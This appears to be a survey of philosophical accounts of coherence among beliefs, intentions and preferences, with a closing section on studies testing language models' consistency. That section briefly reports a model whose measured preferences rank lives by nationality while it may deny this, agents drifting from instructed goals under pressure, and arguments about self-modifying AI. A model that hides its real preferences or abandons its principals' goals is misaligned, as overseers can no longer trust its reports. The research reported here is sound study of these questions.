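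The problem affects intentions as well. Suppose Nadia intends to take the train to Leeds, hears that the drivers are on strike, and decides to go by car instead. Sartre's student keeps switching between staying and leaving without learning anything new. Both are coherent at every moment under the original definition, but the extended one would count both as incoherent, because neither of them can carry out both intentions. Neither definition distinguishes Nadia, who had a reason to change her mind, from the student, who did not.

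## Coherence as possible joint success, and its rivals, from 2022

If coherence only requires that a person's attitudes could all match the world together, then a man who believes he ought to apologise but does not intend to is coherent, because his belief could still be true. Fink started from much the same idea but concluded that the man is incoherent. He holds that attitudes are structurally irrational if they cannot all succeed together, and that a belief about what one ought to do needs more than truth to succeed.

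### What attitudes aim at

Fink is concerned only with success conditions, which are what an attitude aims at by its nature, so that it is defective if they fail. A woman might count her decision to go to a bar as a success because she met the love of her life there. If she had met nobody, she might have been disappointed, but her intention would not have been defective, because she intended only to go.

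To find these aims, he looks for dispositions an attitude must have to be the kind of attitude it is. These dispositions follow the two directions of fit. A person who intends to open a window tends to open it, which gives her intention something to carry out. A person who believes that the cat is on the mat tends to stop believing it when she sees that the mat is empty, which gives her belief a standard of correctness.

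| Attitude | Correct only if | Carried out only if |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that *p* | *p* is true | (nothing listed) |
| Intention to do *A* | It is not the case that one ought not to do *A* | One does *A* |
| Belief that one ought to do *A* | One ought to do *A*, and *A* is possible | If one ought to do *A*, one does it |
| Preference for *A* over *B*, as a comparative desire | *A* has more of some quality than *B* | One does not do *B* |
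| Preference for *A* over *B*, as a conditional intention | (nothing listed) | One does not do *B* |

Under these conditions, an intention can be defective even if the person carries it out. Suppose the man who needs his sister's medicine steals it, as he intended. His intention was still incorrect if he ought not to steal. Fink does not rely on this condition to explain the standard cases of irrationality, but it has a consequence for them. If the man also believed that he ought not to steal, his belief and intention could not both succeed, because the belief would be correct only if he ought not to steal, and the intention only if he had no such obligation.

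A man who believes he ought to apologise normally tends to do it, but he may lose this tendency if he learns that he owes nobody an apology. In the third row, Fink therefore requires only that he apologise *if* he really ought to. Some philosophers think judgements about what one ought to do are closer to intentions than to beliefs. On their view, such a judgement succeeds only if the person acts on it.

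The last row covers preferences that consist in an intention to do one thing and not another if one does either. For example, a diner might intend to have the monkfish and not the chicken if he has either. His intention does not fail if he has neither dish. It fails only if he has the chicken, so its success condition is that he does not have the chicken.

### Two stages and two derivations

In the first stage of the account, Fink holds that a set of attitudes is irrational if and only if it is metaphysically impossible for all their success conditions to hold together. This explains what is wrong with contradictory beliefs and contradictory intentions. But it does not cover the man who fails to intend to apologise, because a missing intention has no success condition.

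The second stage adds the facts about which attitudes the person has and lacks at the time. Let *A* stand for "he apologises", O(*A*) for "he ought to apologise", and I(*A*) for "he intends to apologise". The man believes that he ought to apologise, and that he will do so only if he intends to. If both beliefs succeed, then:

1. O(*A*)
2. O(*A*) → *A*
3. *A* → I(*A*)

These could all be true. But he does not have the intention, so the second stage adds:

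4. ¬I(*A*)

Together, 1 and 2 entail that he apologises. This and 3 entail that he intends to, which contradicts 4. So as long as he lacks the intention, at least one of his beliefs must fail.

The derivation depends on his belief that he will apologise only if he intends to. This belief plays the same role as the second condition in Broome's enkratic requirement.

Means-end incoherence works the same way. A woman intends to officiate at a wedding (*W*) and believes that she will do so only if she intends to get ordained, I(*G*). If both attitudes succeed, *W* and *W* → I(*G*) are true, so I(*G*) is true as well. But she does not intend to get ordained, so the two attitudes cannot both succeed.

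Having an intention can cause the same trouble as lacking one. Suppose a man with insomnia intends to fall asleep but believes he will fall asleep only if he does not intend to. If both attitudes succeeded, he would not intend to fall asleep, but he does.

The second stage resembles the clause in the joint-satisfiability definition that requires a person's profile to go on describing her, so the two accounts explain the wedding case in nearly the same way. They disagree about the apology because only one includes line 2.

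### Why the contradiction must follow by logic

Suppose a citizen of Gotham believes that Batman is a hero and that Bruce Wayne is not. They are the same man, so it is metaphysically impossible for both beliefs to be true, and the second stage implies that she is irrational. But she may have had no way to find out who Batman is. The second stage also implies that a person is irrational if he has the single intention to be married to a bachelor, even if he doesn't understand the word "bachelor".

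The traditional excuse for the second person is that irrationality requires a mismatch between at least two attitudes. Fink rejects this rule because it does not cover the citizen, who has two beliefs. It would also excuse someone who held the single belief that it is both raining and not raining.

His third stage instead requires the contradiction to follow by formal logic. The citizen's beliefs have the form "*a* is a hero" and "*b* is not a hero", from which no contradiction follows. A contradiction would follow if she also believed that Batman was Bruce Wayne. The person who believes "*p* and not-*p*" counts as incoherent because his belief is contradictory in form. "He is married to someone who is a bachelor" has the form "there is someone who is *M* and *B*", which is consistent.

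Fink also mentions Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Suppose it is false, and a mathematician believes it along with the axioms of arithmetic. Her beliefs cannot all be true, so she is irrational under the second stage, although nobody could show her the mistake.

The case is a good reason to reject the second stage, but the third stage does not deal with it. If the conjecture is false, some even number is not the sum of two primes. A proof from the axioms could show this by checking every pair of smaller numbers that add up to it. So a contradiction follows from the mathematician's beliefs by logic alone, even if the number is so large that nobody could write out the proof.

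### What the person can infer and what she may deny

Fink therefore adds that the person must be able to infer the contradiction. She meets this condition if she would infer it were she to consider her attitudes and their success conditions and use her full powers of reasoning. The condition excuses the mathematician. Fink does not require that the person be able to bring the attitudes to mind unaided, because he wants the account to cover unconscious prejudices.

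Under this condition, two people can have exactly the same attitudes, yet only the better logician is irrational. That is reasonable if we are deciding whom to criticize. It is less convincing as an account of coherence, because the mathematician's beliefs conflict whether or not she can discover the conflict. We could accept both points by saying that her beliefs are incoherent but that she is not irrational for having them.

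The final condition concerns people who justifiably deny that there is a problem. They may justifiably believe that the inference to the contradiction is invalid, or that the contradiction is true. Fink imagines a dialetheist who believes on good evidence that everything in her book is true, and also that no book contains only truths. She has a careful theory on which some contradictions are true, so she thinks both beliefs can succeed. Similarly, a philosopher with a serious argument that betterness can be cyclic might have cyclic preferences without being irrational. Fink sets a high standard of justification and suspects that only a handful of specialists meet it.

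An ordinary author who believes each claim in her book, and also believes that at least one is false, gets no such exemption. She accepts normal logic and can easily see that her beliefs cannot all be true, so she is irrational on the finished account. Those who think she is rational will find that the account excuses the wrong person. She seems justified because she has good evidence for each of her beliefs, which doesn't require an unusual theory of logic.

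### Akrasia and cyclic preferences under the two accounts

The disagreement about akrasia depends on whether a belief about what one ought to do succeeds just by being true or must also lead to action. One could object that the man's belief succeeds if it is true, and that the failure is his own. Fink would answer that believing one ought to do something essentially involves a tendency to do it. But a woman with severe depression may be sure that she ought to answer her letters and feel no inclination to. Fink could say that her illness blocks the tendency without removing it, much as packing a glass in foam prevents it from breaking without making it less fragile.

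This view is possible, but people who doubt that akrasia is incoherent will probably also doubt that the tendency is essential. Although the derivation won't persuade them, it shows exactly what they have to deny.

The accounts also differ on the philosopher with cyclic preferences about his Saturday. On the joint-satisfiability view, his preferences are judgements about what is better, and these judgements cannot all be true.

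Fink's verdict depends on what the preferences consist in. If they are comparative desires, they succeed only if writing has more of some quality than volunteering, volunteering more than television, and television more than writing. This is a contradiction in formal logic only if "more than" counts as part of the logic rather than part of the subject matter, and Fink leaves open which it is. If it is part of the subject matter, the philosopher is irrational only if he also believes, as nearly everyone does, that "more than" cannot run in a circle.

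If the preferences are conditional intentions, they succeed if he does not volunteer, watch television or write. He can avoid all three by going for a walk, so his preferences alone do not make him irrational. They do make him irrational if he also believes he will do one of the three, or prefers doing one of them to doing none.

But the condition for these preferences seems too strict. Suppose a woman prefers cycling to driving but intends to drive because her bicycle is broken. If her preference is a conditional intention, it cannot succeed together with her intention to drive, because it succeeds only if she does not drive. She would then be irrational just because she could not have what she preferred. Fink could avoid this by applying the condition only when both options are open. The philosopher would still be irrational if he believed that all three of his options were open and that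 he would take one of them.

### Whether all the attitudes could be knowledge

The father in Kolodny's example believes that his son is innocent and also that the evidence does not support this. Both beliefs could be true, so they pass Fink's test unless we add a condition about evidence. In *Coherence and Knowability*, Rosa (2022) uses a more demanding standard of success. He holds that incoherent attitudes are bad because they cannot all be knowledgeable at the same time.

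The father cannot know both things, because knowledge requires evidence. Fullhart and Martinez's stricter condition on belief leads to the same conclusion. Unlike the guarantee view, this explanation does not require that at least one of his beliefs goes against his evidence, so it works even if, as some philosophers think, misleading evidence can support both.

Missing beliefs, such as the one Ines lacks about the library, are harder for Rosa to account for, because a person can know the premises without having drawn the conclusion. He therefore calls a missing belief knowledgeable if the person is not in a position to know what they don't believe. If Ines's two beliefs about the holiday were knowledge, she would be in a position to know that the library is closed. So her two beliefs and her missing belief cannot all be knowledgeable.

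He treats suspended judgement similarly, counting it as knowledgeable if the person is in a position to know neither answer. Suppose someone believes that Ruth is an atheist philosopher but suspends judgement about whether all philosophers are theists. Anyone who knew this about Ruth would be in a position to know that not all philosophers are theists, so the belief and the suspended judgement cannot both be knowledgeable.

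Rosa's simplest proposal for credences is to treat them as beliefs about probabilities. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that Lucy is a feminist bank teller and 0.7 that she is a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so nobody could know both that the first claim is 80 percent probable and that the second is only 70 percent probable.

People often lack the skill to work out what follows from what they know. Someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic but cannot prove some theorem does not seem to be in a position to know that theorem. Rosa suggests that such a person could still count as being in that position if she knows the theorem in some possible future where she has become a better reasoner. Or we could ask only what is possible for ideal reasoners.

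Rosa commits himself only to the claim that incoherent combinations cannot be fully knowledgeable, not to the converse, that every combination that cannot be fully knowledgeable is incoherent. He can therefore allow that the preface writer is coherent, although her inconsistent beliefs cannot all be knowledge. With either suggestion, the converse would bring back closure and all of Harman's objections to it.

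This caution is wise. Before a lottery draw, a person might believe that her ticket will lose and also believe that she does not know this. She cannot know both things, because she can know the second only if she does not know the first. Yet her view of her chances seems sensible. Because of this caution, however, the thesis explains what is bad about incoherent attitudes without identifying which attitudes are incoherent.

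Rosa tentatively extends the idea to practical attitudes. An intention at its best would be carried out, and a preference at its best would rank a better option above a worse one. For missing intentions, he suggests something like being in a position to intend successfully. The parallel with missing beliefs is weak, because I am in a position to intend successfully to hop across the room, but my lack of this intention is no failure of any kind.

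### Lee's dilemma

Lee argues in *Coherence as the Possibility of Joint Success?* that existing accounts of this kind face a dilemma. With the standard conditions for success, they have consequences that are hard to accept. If defenders change the conditions to avoid these, the accounts no longer explain some central cases of incoherence.

The earlier problem about desires is of this kind, because the change that excuses the party guest also excuses Ines when she cares about the library and ignores what her beliefs imply.

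Lee proposes that a person's attitudes are coherent if and only if it is logically possible for all of them to fulfil their "primary and secondary functional goals". Including secondary goals can help the account explain more cases of incoherence. For example, we might say that the primary goal of believing that one ought to apologise is to be right about this, and that a secondary goal is to get one to apologise. Akrasia would then be incoherent for much the same reason as on Fink's account.

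The proposal depends on the case for each secondary goal. If we assign goals to an attitude because they give the verdicts we want, the goals don't explain those verdicts. We need independent grounds for assigning them, perhaps from the attitude's role in reasoning and action.

### Attitudes that are merely unrelated

Fogal and Risberg reject the whole approach because it treats coherence as the absence of incoherence. They start from nine combinations of attitudes.

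| | Fit together | Clash | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It is raining; if it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet | It is raining; if it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are not wet | It is raining; a dropped egg will break; Washington is the U.S. capital |
| Preferences | Strawberries over apples; apples over cherries; strawberries over cherries | Strawberries over apples; apples over cherries; cherries over strawberries | Strawberries over apples; *Star Wars* over *Star Trek*; talking with people over talking with parrots |
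| Intentions and a belief | Intends to run; believes she must get out of bed to run; intends to get out of bed | Intends to run; believes she must get out of bed to run; intends not to get out of bed | Intends to run; believes she must buy pasta to make dinner; intends to call her mother |

An account based only on whether the attitudes could all succeed treats the first and third columns alike. Fogal and Risberg compare this to treating pleasure as the mere absence of pain, which ignores the difference between enjoying a conversation and getting over a migraine. By contrast, there is nothing between visible and invisible, since an object that is not visible is invisible.

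They list seven accounts with the same general form, including those of Fink, Rosa and Brunero. On each account, attitudes are incoherent if and only if it is guaranteed that they do not all have some good property, such as success. The obvious way to extend these accounts would be to say that attitudes fit together if it is guaranteed that at least one of them has the property, or that all of them do.

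Both extensions fail. Suppose a man intends to cause himself pain, believes that to do so he must cause someone else pain, and intends to cause someone else pain. His attitudes fit together, but nothing guarantees that any of them will succeed.

A better extension, which Fogal and Risberg credit to Fullhart and Martinez, is roughly that attitudes fit together if the success of some guarantees the success of the others. If the man causes himself pain and his belief is true, he must also have caused someone else pain. But the belief that it is either raining or not raining cannot be false, so it would fit together with the belief that Washington is the U.S. capital.

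Fogal and Risberg conclude that we should doubt these accounts even as accounts of incoherence, because opposites such as tall and short usually have parallel explanations. This is the weakest part of their argument. Someone with unrelated beliefs about rain, eggs and Washington has done nothing wrong, so philosophers who want to know what rationality forbids may not need to explain what makes attitudes support one another. But the nine combinations show that these philosophers have explained only half of what people ordinarily mean by coherence.

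### Coherence as support

In their own account, Fogal and Risberg distinguish two kinds of support. A person's reasons give her attitudes substantive support. Her attitudes also give one another structural support, whether or not she has good reasons for any of them. For example, a committed conspiracy theorist's distrust of vaccines may have plenty of structural support from his other beliefs but hardly any substantive support.

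To work out what a person's attitudes support, we suppose that she has decisive reasons for them and ask what other attitudes those reasons would favor. The woman in the example intends to run and believes that she must get out of bed to do so. If she had decisive reasons for both attitudes, they would also give her strong reason to intend to get out of bed. So her actual attitudes strongly support that intention, even if she has no good reason to run. Fogal and Risberg offer this test as a guide that may have exceptions.

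Attitudes are then coherent to the extent that they support one another, incoherent to the extent that they oppose one another, and neutral if they do neither. In each combination in the first column, the first two attitudes together support the third. In the third column, no attitude supports or opposes any other.

The second column is less uniform. Any two of the clashing beliefs oppose the third, and the same is true of the cyclic preferences. But the last row has only two oppositions. The intention to run and the belief about getting out of bed together oppose the intention to stay in bed, and the belief and the intention to stay in bed together oppose the intention to run. The two intentions do not oppose the belief, because reasons to run and reasons to stay in bed are not evidence that one can run without getting up.

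This explains why some ways of removing a clash are bad. The woman may give up either intention in light of her other attitudes, but she may not conclude from her two intentions that she can run in bed. Defenders of wide-scope requirements need an extra rule to forbid that inference. So although the support account describes attitudes at a single time, it also gives some guidance about how to change them.

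Support and opposition come in degrees, which might help with the preface paradox. Fogal and Risberg allow that probability may measure part of the support among beliefs, though it does not extend to intentions or preferences. If a book makes 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, learning that at least one is false lowers the probability of any particular claim only to about 0.984. The author's belief that there is an error therefore barely opposes each of her other beliefs. By contrast, any two of the cook's three beliefs strongly oppose the third. So the account could imply that the author is only slightly incoherent without implying that her beliefs are consistent.

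The support account has trouble with missing attitudes. If the woman intends to run, believes that she must now intend to get out of bed, and has no intention either way, none of her attitudes conflicts with another. Fogal and Risberg say it is not obvious that someone is automatically irrational for lacking an attitude that her other attitudes support, though their account does imply that the woman is under strong pressure to form the intention. But most philosophers treat failing to intend the necessary means as a standard case of incoherence, and Fink's second stage explains it directly. The man who does not intend to apologise raises the same problem, because on the support account his attitudes clearly clash only if he intends *not* to apologise.

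The account also relies on our judgements about which reasons carry over from one attitude to another. Those judgements are easy to make in the nine combinations. Fink tries to derive a conflict from what the attitudes aim at, so his account explains more if he is right about the aims. If he is wrong, Fogal and Risberg's account is unaffected, because they can accept that the attitudes conflict without saying what would count as success for each.

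## Whether language models are coherent, from 2023

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token, roughly the next word, of a text. Since 2023, researchers have used bets, rankings and long simulated tasks to test whether these models' answers and actions are consistent with one another. But a contradiction in a model's answers is a failure of rationality only if the model has attitudes that ought to cohere. A telephone directory that lists two different numbers for the same dentist contains an error, but it is not irrational, because it has no attitudes.

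### Which models have beliefs to assess

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of standards that apply to her, whereas no such standards apply to a toaster, so it is arational.

Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states may represent the world and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if she isn't one. In pre-training, a model learns to match the statistics of a body of text. Its internal states serve that purpose if they help to predict the text, even when the text is false. The model might build an internal picture of the world to help it predict, but if a simpler and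 less accurate picture predicted the text better, that picture would serve the purpose better. They conclude that models with only this training are generally arational.

Most models that people use have had further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. If the raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true, and can then be beliefs. A model could also acquire beliefs through a camera that connects it to its surroundings, or through training on text that its developers chose because it was true, but not through training on text that merely happens to be true.

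Once a model's states aim at truth, the usual arguments for coherence apply to them, including Joyce's accuracy argument for the laws of probability. Demanding coherence of a purely pre-trained model would be odd, because the text it is trained to match is full of contradictions.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the objection that raters reward what they believe to be true, rather than what is true. Raters may also reward answers that sound confident or agree with them, so a model's states could have mixed aims. Whether a model has beliefs then depends on how its developers trained it, and the answer might vary by topic.

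### Reading credences from next-token probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, whereas credences are in whole propositions. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two with the Minimal Assent Connection. They give the model the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and ask how likely it is to continue with an assent, such as "yes" or "indeed".

Let as(*p*) be the total probability of all the ways of assenting, and ds(*p*) the total probability of all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence in *p* is then:

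cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Suppose we ask a model whether Paris is in France, and it gives a probability of 0.72 to assenting, 0.08 to dissenting, and 0.20 to evasions such as "As an AI language model, I cannot address this." Its credence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. Using 0.72 instead would count the evasions as doubt that Paris is in France.

A model can be incoherent under this definition. Suppose the same model gives probability 0.24 to assenting and 0.56 to dissenting when asked whether Paris is *not* in France. Its credence in the negation is then 0.3, and the two credences add up to 1.2, when coherence requires 1. Hofweber and colleagues could have defined assent to the negation as dissent from the original claim, but then the two credences would add up to 1 for every model.

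Their method captures only the beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that could lie. It also relies on one wording of the question. If the same model gave a credence of 0.6 when asked "Is it true that *p*?", it would be unclear which number was its credence. One can object on these grounds that a model has no stable beliefs to assess, only tendencies to continue text in certain ways. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoid the issue by treating coherence as a property of a model's responses, whether or not they correspond to beliefs.

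People's answers also vary with the wording of a question, and we still say they have beliefs. But the more a model's answers depend on irrelevant wording, the harder it is to tell whether it has conflicting beliefs or none. Testing its answers is still useful either way, because a person who relies on two conflicting forecasts will plan badly.

Hofweber and colleagues apply coherence requirements only to what a model believes at one time. They think conditionalization does not yet apply to language models, because it requires evidence and these models don't perceive anything. When developers edit a model to correct a false belief, the model isn't responding to a reason. But they seem to rule out conditionalization too quickly for a model that reads a document during a conversation and answers differently afterwards, since the document plays much the same role as testimony does for a person.

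Failures are also hard to interpret. A model that gives contradictory answers may have failed to meet the requirements of coherence, or it may have learned its contradictory training text well. Researchers need control over the training text to separate these explanations. Hofweber and colleagues report early work of this kind by Peter Hase and others, who trained a new model on partly artificial text. The model's probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence in the text, but existing methods of updating models fell far short of what conditionalization requires.

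### Forecasts and their negations

A simple test is to ask a model for the probability of an event, ask separately for the probability that it won't happen, and check whether the answers add up to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures failures by the profit that someone could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. It imagines a market maker, a program that sets prices and adjusts them as people trade. If the model's forecast for an event is *a* and its forecast for the negation is *b*, the guaranteed profit works out at:

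−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

The profit is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1, and a pair of forecasts fails the check if the profit is at least 0.01. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.55 pass, with a profit of about 0.003, but forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 fail, with a profit of about 0.016, even though their total is closer to 1. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability changes the odds a lot.

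Andrews and Sarkar's test covers more relations between events. They gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges. Combining the ranges gives 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The models answered each question in a separate session, as they would if different users had asked. The study covered 15 models and 100 combinations of stock and date from late 2025.

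In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model's probability was 0.4 for a slightly negative return and 0.3833 for a slightly positive one. Its probability for one or the other should have been their sum, 0.7833, but was 0.8167. Someone betting at these probabilities could buy a third of a bet on each narrow range, sell a third of a bet on the wide one, and make about 0.011 whatever happened.

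Andrews and Sarkar's measure is the largest such profit per unit staked. If *pᵢ* is the forecast for event *i*, *bᵢ* the amount bet on it, and *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't, the profit is:

max over *b* of (min over *j* of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)), where the sizes of the bets add up to at most 1

This number also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence. In the example, raising both narrow forecasts by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by the same amount would make the three coherent.

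The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The average profit against it was 0.002, so on average, changing each of its forecasts by at most 0.2 percentage points would make them coherent. The average profit against Mistral Small 3.2 was about 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150 percent would be perfectly coherent.

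Forecasts were less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Adding questions about pairs of stocks, such as whether both would rise, increased the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's entire average profit in the simpler test.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer, because the laws of probability require equal credences in equivalent claims. Andrews and Sarkar kept the events the same and found that coherence also depended on what else was in the prompt. Coherence improved when they added a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range, and worsened when they added a news headline or instructions on how to forecast. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence by a factor of ten.

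Every session used the same model and, in the basic test, the same price history, whereas Christensen's married couple may have seen different forecasts. This weakens the objection that separate sessions, like the couple, need not have matching credences. The objection is stronger when the prompts contain different information. A headline may be a good reason to change a forecast, so the answers should fit together only if every question comes with the same headline, as in Andrews and Sarkar's test.

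*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also checks conditional probabilities. It compares a model's probabilities for two claims with its probability for one given the other, using a logic in which claims can have a third value besides true and false. For any model and subject, at most 0.21 percent of the combinations were exactly coherent. But exact coherence is a poor standard for measured numbers, because a discrepancy in the last decimal place counts as a failure. The changes needed to make the probabilities coherent were typically modest.

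### Preferences between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices form a consistent ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

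They then looked for a ranking that would explain these probabilities. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some randomness in the choices. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

For example, if *x* has an average utility of 1 and *y* of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, a model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time. The model's preferences are more coherent the better these averages and variances predict choices that the researchers did not use to calculate them.

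The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. When asked a question to answer in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models picked their highest-ranked outcome more than 60 percent of the time.

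However, preferences can easily be acyclic by accident. A program that always chose the longer description would have no cycles in its preferences, and a utility function would fit its choices very well. Mazeika and colleagues have stronger evidence of coherence than acyclicity, since the larger models also came closer to valuing gambles by expected utility. But their evidence is about whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, and consistent choices can still conflict with the model's stated principles. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they add that it may deny this preference if asked directly.

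Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that results of this kind depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and varied the format by reversing the order of the answer options or having the model reply with a number instead of words. All five models changed some of their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation among the opinions of people in 15 countries.

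They also repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' study, but let the model answer that it was indifferent. The main findings did not replicate.

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models often favored one letter, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome it stood for. GPT-4o chose "A" both when "A" was a car and "B" was $3,000 and when the two were swapped. It reliably chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that a model expresses indifference by sticking to one letter. In support, they showed that averaging the choices over both orders made utilities fit them better. But averaging would also help if the model simply had a bias towards one letter that showed up in close cases, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem.

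The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and its smaller version with different phrasings, languages and option labels, and the rankings hardly changed. But the models had to choose one of two outcomes every time. A slight tendency can produce a stable ranking when the choice is forced and disappear when "no preference" is an allowed answer. The ranking of lives by country is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o would act on such a preference if it had other options.

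### Keeping to a goal over time

Tests that use forecasts and choices between outcomes check whether a model's answers are coherent when nothing has happened between them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents, meaning language models that can use tools, keep to a goal during a long task. Each agent bought and sold stocks for a simulated investment firm. Its instructions set a goal, such as maximizing profits, and messages from clients and staff then pressed it to pursue a competing one, such as minimizing emissions. The stocks were designed so that the same money could not serve both goals.

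They scored drift by comparing each agent's behaviour under pressure with its behaviour without it. If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, its score was 0.2. When the goal was to maximize profits, the four models they tested, all from 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and the more capable ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that maximizing profits was the agent's "one and only goal".

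Agents had more difficulty in another version, where they had to pursue profits until the firm reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters of pursuing profits. Even after 64 quarters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks following the switch, although in the hardest conditions it was slow to sell a few of the old ones. In general, agents were better at not buying the wrong stocks than at selling those they already held.

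To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first part of the task with meaningless filler of the same length. The agents drifted little, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main problem. But when only the agent's own earlier messages were replaced with random text, drift increased with the number of such messages. Arike and colleagues suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behavior, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

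*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. Many newer models therefore still seem prone to copying a pattern, even though direct pressure no longer makes them drift.

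Both studies measure whether an agent follows its current instructions, which can differ from whether its attitudes cohere over time. Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's instructions after 15 quarters, from maximizing profits to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept maximizing profits. This counts as a failure in the test, but an agent that keeps its old goal is steadier than one that switches. Whether the agent missed the change or ignored it, doing so involves no attitude that conflicts with its earlier ones.

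An agent can also steadily pursue goals that it can't achieve together. If the instructions had told it to maximize profits and minimize emissions, it could have split its budget in half every quarter without drifting. To detect that problem, someone would have to check whether the goals are compatible.

### Error and randomness

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in another sense. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its average error into bias, which is the error of its typical answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one another:

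error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. The table applies this to three imaginary models and a question whose correct answer is 10.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model in the last row is much more accurate than the model in the first row, but it has the highest possible error-incoherence because all of its error is random.

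Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question also had more random errors than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy, so the fact that harder questions take more reasoning does not fully explain the result.

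Long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the randomness. When the researchers set the models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons for longer on attempts where it is already unsure, which would make length a symptom of uncertainty. Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence, since variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers. But an agent often can't average its actions, because it can't undo the first one to try again.

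Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future systems are more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable mistakes than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They note that training a system on a badly chosen objective could change this, but they did not test that possibility.

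A model can have low error-incoherence and still be incoherent in the philosophers' sense. A model that always answered "yes" when asked whether a claim was true, and also when asked whether its negation was true, would have no variance, so its error-incoherence would be zero. Conversely, a model that gave a different answer on each attempt might have consistent reasons for its answer each time.

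### Whether advanced AI will become coherent

Some writers use money-pump arguments to predict that advanced AI systems will come to have coherent preferences. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a system able to improve itself would try to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because they make it waste resources, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start.

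AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, sets out the conditions under which losses from inconsistent preferences would make an AI system more coherent. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across all its preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to matter to it. It must also be able to change its own preferences, and must respond to the losses by becoming more coherent. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but it may be too weak to matter. Developers could also make a system more coherent from outside, though they would mainly want its preferences to match their own.

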